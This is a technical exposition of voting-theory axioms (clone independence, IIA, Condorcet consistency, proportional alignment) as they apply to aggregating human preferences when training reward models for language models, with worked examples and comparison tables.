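Three voters have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each candidate beats one rival, and alphabetical tie-breaking puts a first. Adding c′, a slightly worse copy of c that every voter ranks just below c, puts b first under Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule and LP2. Candidate b beats both c and c′, while a loses to both. Under Copeland's rule, b and c have 2 points each and a has 1, so the tie-break favors b. Under Kemeny's rule, keeping a first would mean reversing two majorities, c over a and c′ over a, while putting b first reverses only a over b. LP2 counts defeats,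 and a now has two.

Plurality has the opposite problem. If four voters prefer a to b and three prefer b to a, a wins. But if a near-copy of a joins the ballot and two of the four like it slightly better than a, then a and its copy get two first places each, and b wins with three.

The rankings above can arise with ordinary features. If a, b and c are at unit vectors and c′ lies just short of c, voters with positive weights produce exactly these rankings. Preference datasets often contain several samples from one model for the same prompt, some of them nearly identical in meaning. The number of such copies depends on chance in sampling, but it can change which response gets the highest reward. Removing near-duplicates before running any of these rules is a simple precaution.

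### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the output's order of a and b depend only on which voters prefer a to b. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule accepts every combination of rankings of three or more candidates and satisfies PO and IIA, its output always follows the same voter's strict preferences.

In one example for Copeland's rule, three voters have the rankings a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, d, a, b. Candidate b ranks above a because b beats c and d, while a beats only b. If the second voter's ranking changes to b, a, c, d, then a beats every other candidate and ranks above b, even though no voter has changed their order of a and b.

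Arrow's theorem applies to LCPO and linear Kemeny when the candidates are unit vectors. It applies to LP2 whatever the features are, because slack makes every ranking possible. With linear rewards, the theorem need not apply to a particular set of candidates. For example, if all the candidates lie on a line, voters can submit only two rankings, and choosing the more popular one satisfies both PO and IIA.

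Literal IIA is also a questionable goal for reward models. Developers fit a reward so that comparisons between some responses can inform the scores of others. A rule that used only direct votes on a and b could not score a response that nobody had compared.

Lederer discusses a weaker condition that Kemeny's rule satisfies. If some candidates occupy consecutive positions in the output, the rule must order them as it would if they were the only candidates. Linear Kemeny fails even this condition in the twenty-candidate example, where it ranks candidates 1 and 2 next to each other but would swap them if they were the only two.

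### Giving minorities a proportional share

The rules so far return a single ranking. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a developer can instead divide probability between responses. Kim et al. begin with two responses that split voters 51 to 49. Standard training without a penalty for departing from the starting model puts all the probability on the majority's choice, and a small shift in opinion moves all of it to the other response.

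They require monotonicity and a weak form of Pareto efficiency, under which a response that every voter prefers to another gets at least as much probability. They also introduce two axioms. Let w_k be the share of voters who rank response k first, and π_k the probability the model assigns to it.

- Population-proportional alignment: π_k/w_k is at least α for every response with supporters, where α > 0 may depend on the profile. The value α = 1 means exact proportionality.
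- Population-bounded manipulability: if the supporters of k misreport their preferences, π_k can't exceed γ₁w_k + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group containing everyone can obtain all the probability.

Picking a random voter's favourite satisfies all four axioms, but pairwise comparisons don't determine how many voters have each favourite. Suppose one population splits equally between the rankings a > b > c, b > a > c and c > a > b. In another, two thirds of voters rank a > b > c and one third rank c > b > a. In both populations, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c by two to one, but b is the favourite of a third of voters in the first and of none in the second.

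The comparisons do provide an upper bound on w_k. Let u_k be the lowest share of votes that k receives against any rival. Everyone who ranks k first votes for it each time, so w_k ≤ u_k. Kim et al. make π_k proportional to u_k. In the example, the bounds are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so a gets half of the probability and b and c get a quarter each. Every response receives at least 75 per cent of its proportional share in either population. They prove that this rule satisfies all four axioms, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2, so a group with 20 per cent of the voters can never push its favourite above 60 per cent probability.

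Proportional alignment is incompatible with giving a Condorcet winner all the probability, as the 51–49 split shows. To let developers choose a point in between, Kim et al. add a parameter β ≥ 0 (unrelated to the β of earlier sections) and make π_k proportional to

u_k · e^(βu_k).

If one of ten responses beats each of the others 55 to 45 and the others all tie, the winner gets 12 per cent of the probability at β = 0, 27 per cent at β = 10 and 90 per cent at β = 42. As β grows without limit, the share of the response with the highest u_k approaches 100 per cent, and a Condorcet winner always has the highest u_k.

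The rule does not satisfy PMC for any finite β. Suppose 30 per cent of voters rank a > b > c, 10 per cent rank b > c > a, 30 per cent rank c > a > b and 30 per cent rank c > b > a. The majority order is c > a > b, but u_a is 0.3 and u_b is 0.4, so b gets more probability than a at every finite β. Kim et al. prove that the limiting rule satisfies PMC, but their version of the axiom accepts ties, and in the limit a and b both get zero probability.

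They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. As β increased, the share of comparisons that the chosen films won against randomly drawn ones rose from 60 to 78 per cent, and the measured α fell from 0.49 to 0. Standard reward-based training also reached 78 per cent with an α of 0. They then fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters, measuring win rates against the original model:

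| Task | Measure | β = 0 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours, simulated voters | Win rate | 61.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| | α | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Answers for pupils or PhD students | Win rate | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| | α | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | Win rate | 84.0% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| | α | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The trade-off is clear in the colour task, where the researchers could read the probabilities directly from the model. It is faint in the other two tasks, where another language model had to classify each answer, and at β = 1 the method was slightly less proportional than DPO. Kim et al. attribute this to noise in the classification and describe the results as initial evidence.

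### Whether the majority should decide

An article from the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago defends Condorcet voting on the grounds that it respects the majority, favours compromise candidates, and stops opinions about a third candidate from deciding a contest between two serious ones. The last claim is true in a narrow sense, since a Condorcet winner remains one when any of the losers withdraw, but Condorcet rules violate IIA, the broader axiom it resembles.

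The argument from compromise matters most for reward models. In the earlier seven-candidate example, the Condorcet winner a* is every voter's second choice. Choosing a random voter's favourite would never select it. Population-proportional alignment doesn't protect it either, because the axiom looks only at first choices. (The rule of Kim et al. does better than the axiom requires and gives a* 40 per cent of the probability at β = 0.)

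Majority rule has the failures described above. Under any rule that satisfies Condorcet's principle, merging groups can overturn a winner they agree on, and a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting. A majority can also leave a large minority with nothing. Separability doesn't force that outcome. Lederer and colleagues prove that the squared Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality, separability, continuity, and a requirement that two weighted rankings divide their disagreements in proportion to their weights. The preference for majorities therefore comes from the Condorcet property, and a developer who rejects that property can still have a rule that combines groups consistently.

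An election for a single office has to leave some voters without their choice, but a model that answers millions of questions can divide its answers among different preferences. That favours proportionality for matters of taste, such as tone or style, but it is a poor principle where the minority is wrong. If 10 per cent of annotators choose a false answer by mistake, proportional alignment requires the model to give that answer some of the time, while a majority rule discards the error.

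### Which rule satisfies which axiom

As the table below shows, linear Kemeny satisfies winner monotonicity, with or without the PO constraint. When a voter moves the winner a up past some candidates, every ranking that puts a first has one fewer reversal for each candidate passed. No other ranking can improve by more, and the original winning ranking still respects all the unanimous pairs, so a remains the winner.

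The logistic majority loss fails majority consistency. In one counterexample, p is at (0, 2), q at (2, −1), r at (−2, −1) and a at (40, 36), with a near-copy a′ at (40 − 10ε, 36 + 9ε) for a small ε > 0. Two voters have the vector (1, 1), one has (1, −1) and two have (−1, 0). The first three voters, a majority, rank a first. The majority preferences among p, q and r form a cycle, which keeps θ short, and the best fit is close to (0.075, 0.090). This fit gives a′ a slightly higher reward than a.

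"Yes" means the axiom has been proved or follows from an argument given here, and "No" means a counterexample or an impossibility theorem refutes it. The entries assume fixed tie-breaking and, except for LP2, voters with feasible rankings. The LP2 column describes LP2's rewards with slack, and the entries for participation and clones concern only first place.

| Axiom | Majority loss (logistic) | LCPO | LP2 | Linear Kemeny | Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Leximax plurality |
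|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PMC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority consistency | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Winner monotonicity | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Participation | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Independence of clones | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| IIA | No | No | No | No | No | No |
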